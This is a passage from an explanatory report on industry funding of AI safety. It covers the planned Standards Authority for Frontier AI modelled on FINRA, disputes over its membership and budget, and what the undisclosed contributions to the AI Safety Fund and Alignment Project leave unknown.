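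These explanations can all be true at once, and the record is only weak evidence for choosing between them. Reputation and a preference for control together fit the record better than a lack of applicants does. Free-riding probably matters too, but companies that contribute for the sake of their reputation would probably pay little even if nobody could free-ride.

### The planned standards body

A much more expensive shared organisation may follow. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an American organisation that sets rules for brokers and is funded by the securities industry. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working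 to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) also described it as a plan on 28 September. On this evidence, it is too early to call the authority an existing organisation.

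Reports differ on how far the preparations had gone. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to be chief executive, and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden, as another possible head. The Chinese journalist 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which also draws on The Information, that the companies had not yet formally approached some of the people on their list. Both accounts could be right if the companies had contacted only a few candidates.

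Hassabis wrote that funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because the organisation would have to hire leading technical staff and buy computing power for large-scale tests. None of these reports gives a budget or a formula for sharing costs. The budget will depend largely on whether the authority tests models itself, which the companies had not decided. A small staff could write standards for reporting accidents and accredit outside auditors. Testing every new model would cost far more, and might duplicate work by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that already does such testing.

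American brokers who deal with the public must generally belong to FINRA and pay its fees, so they can't avoid the fees by leaving. The plan reported in September doesn't give the AI authority the power to require membership or fees. According to 李, the membership rules were still undecided, and Meta and many developers of freely downloadable models were not expected to be part of the first evaluations.

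Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, arguing that each company should be responsible for its own products. If the authority makes AI safer and reassures the public, Meta would share the benefit without paying. But Zuckerberg opposes the organisation itself, so this isn't simple free-riding. Smaller companies fear that the three founders will write rules others can't afford to meet. Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel".

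The three companies may still have enough reason to pay for the authority themselves. It could protect them from stricter regulation, settle what their existing promises require and make customers more confident. Because these benefits go mainly to the companies that take part, the authority could attract far more money than a research fund, and its budget would be weak evidence of how willing companies are to pay for research that anyone can use. 李 also quotes a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and suspected that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations mainly to answer public concern.

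### What the missing figures hide

The AI Safety Fund's contributors have never published their individual shares, so any estimate of what the four companies gave depends heavily on how much of the $12 million came from philanthropists. The companies gave an average of $2.5 million each if philanthropists gave $2 million, but only $1 million each if philanthropists gave $8 million, which would be two-thirds of the fund.

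A single total doesn't show how much each company paid, which would help explain why they contributed. Olson's theory predicts that the company with the most to gain will pay the largest share. Equal payments would suggest a negotiated split, and a large payment from the poorest company would suggest that some contributors cared about more than profit.

The Alignment Project offers its researchers cloud computing and access to AI models along with money, but it isn't clear from the February 2026 announcements how much of the £27 million was cash. If some of it was spare computing power, the companies may have given up less than the total implies.

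Finally, the announcements don't show whether any contributions were conditional. Perhaps Microsoft joined the Alignment Project only because OpenAI did, or Google would have left the AI Safety Fund if another founder had refused to pay. Either would be valuable evidence that conditional pledges work among AI companies, but a list of contributors wouldn't reveal it. To test for crowding out, an outsider would also need to know what each company gave to other safety research before and after it joined a pool. The only company contribution to either safety pool with an amount in these announcements is OpenAI's £5.6 million, which isn't enough to show how companies respond to each other's gifts.
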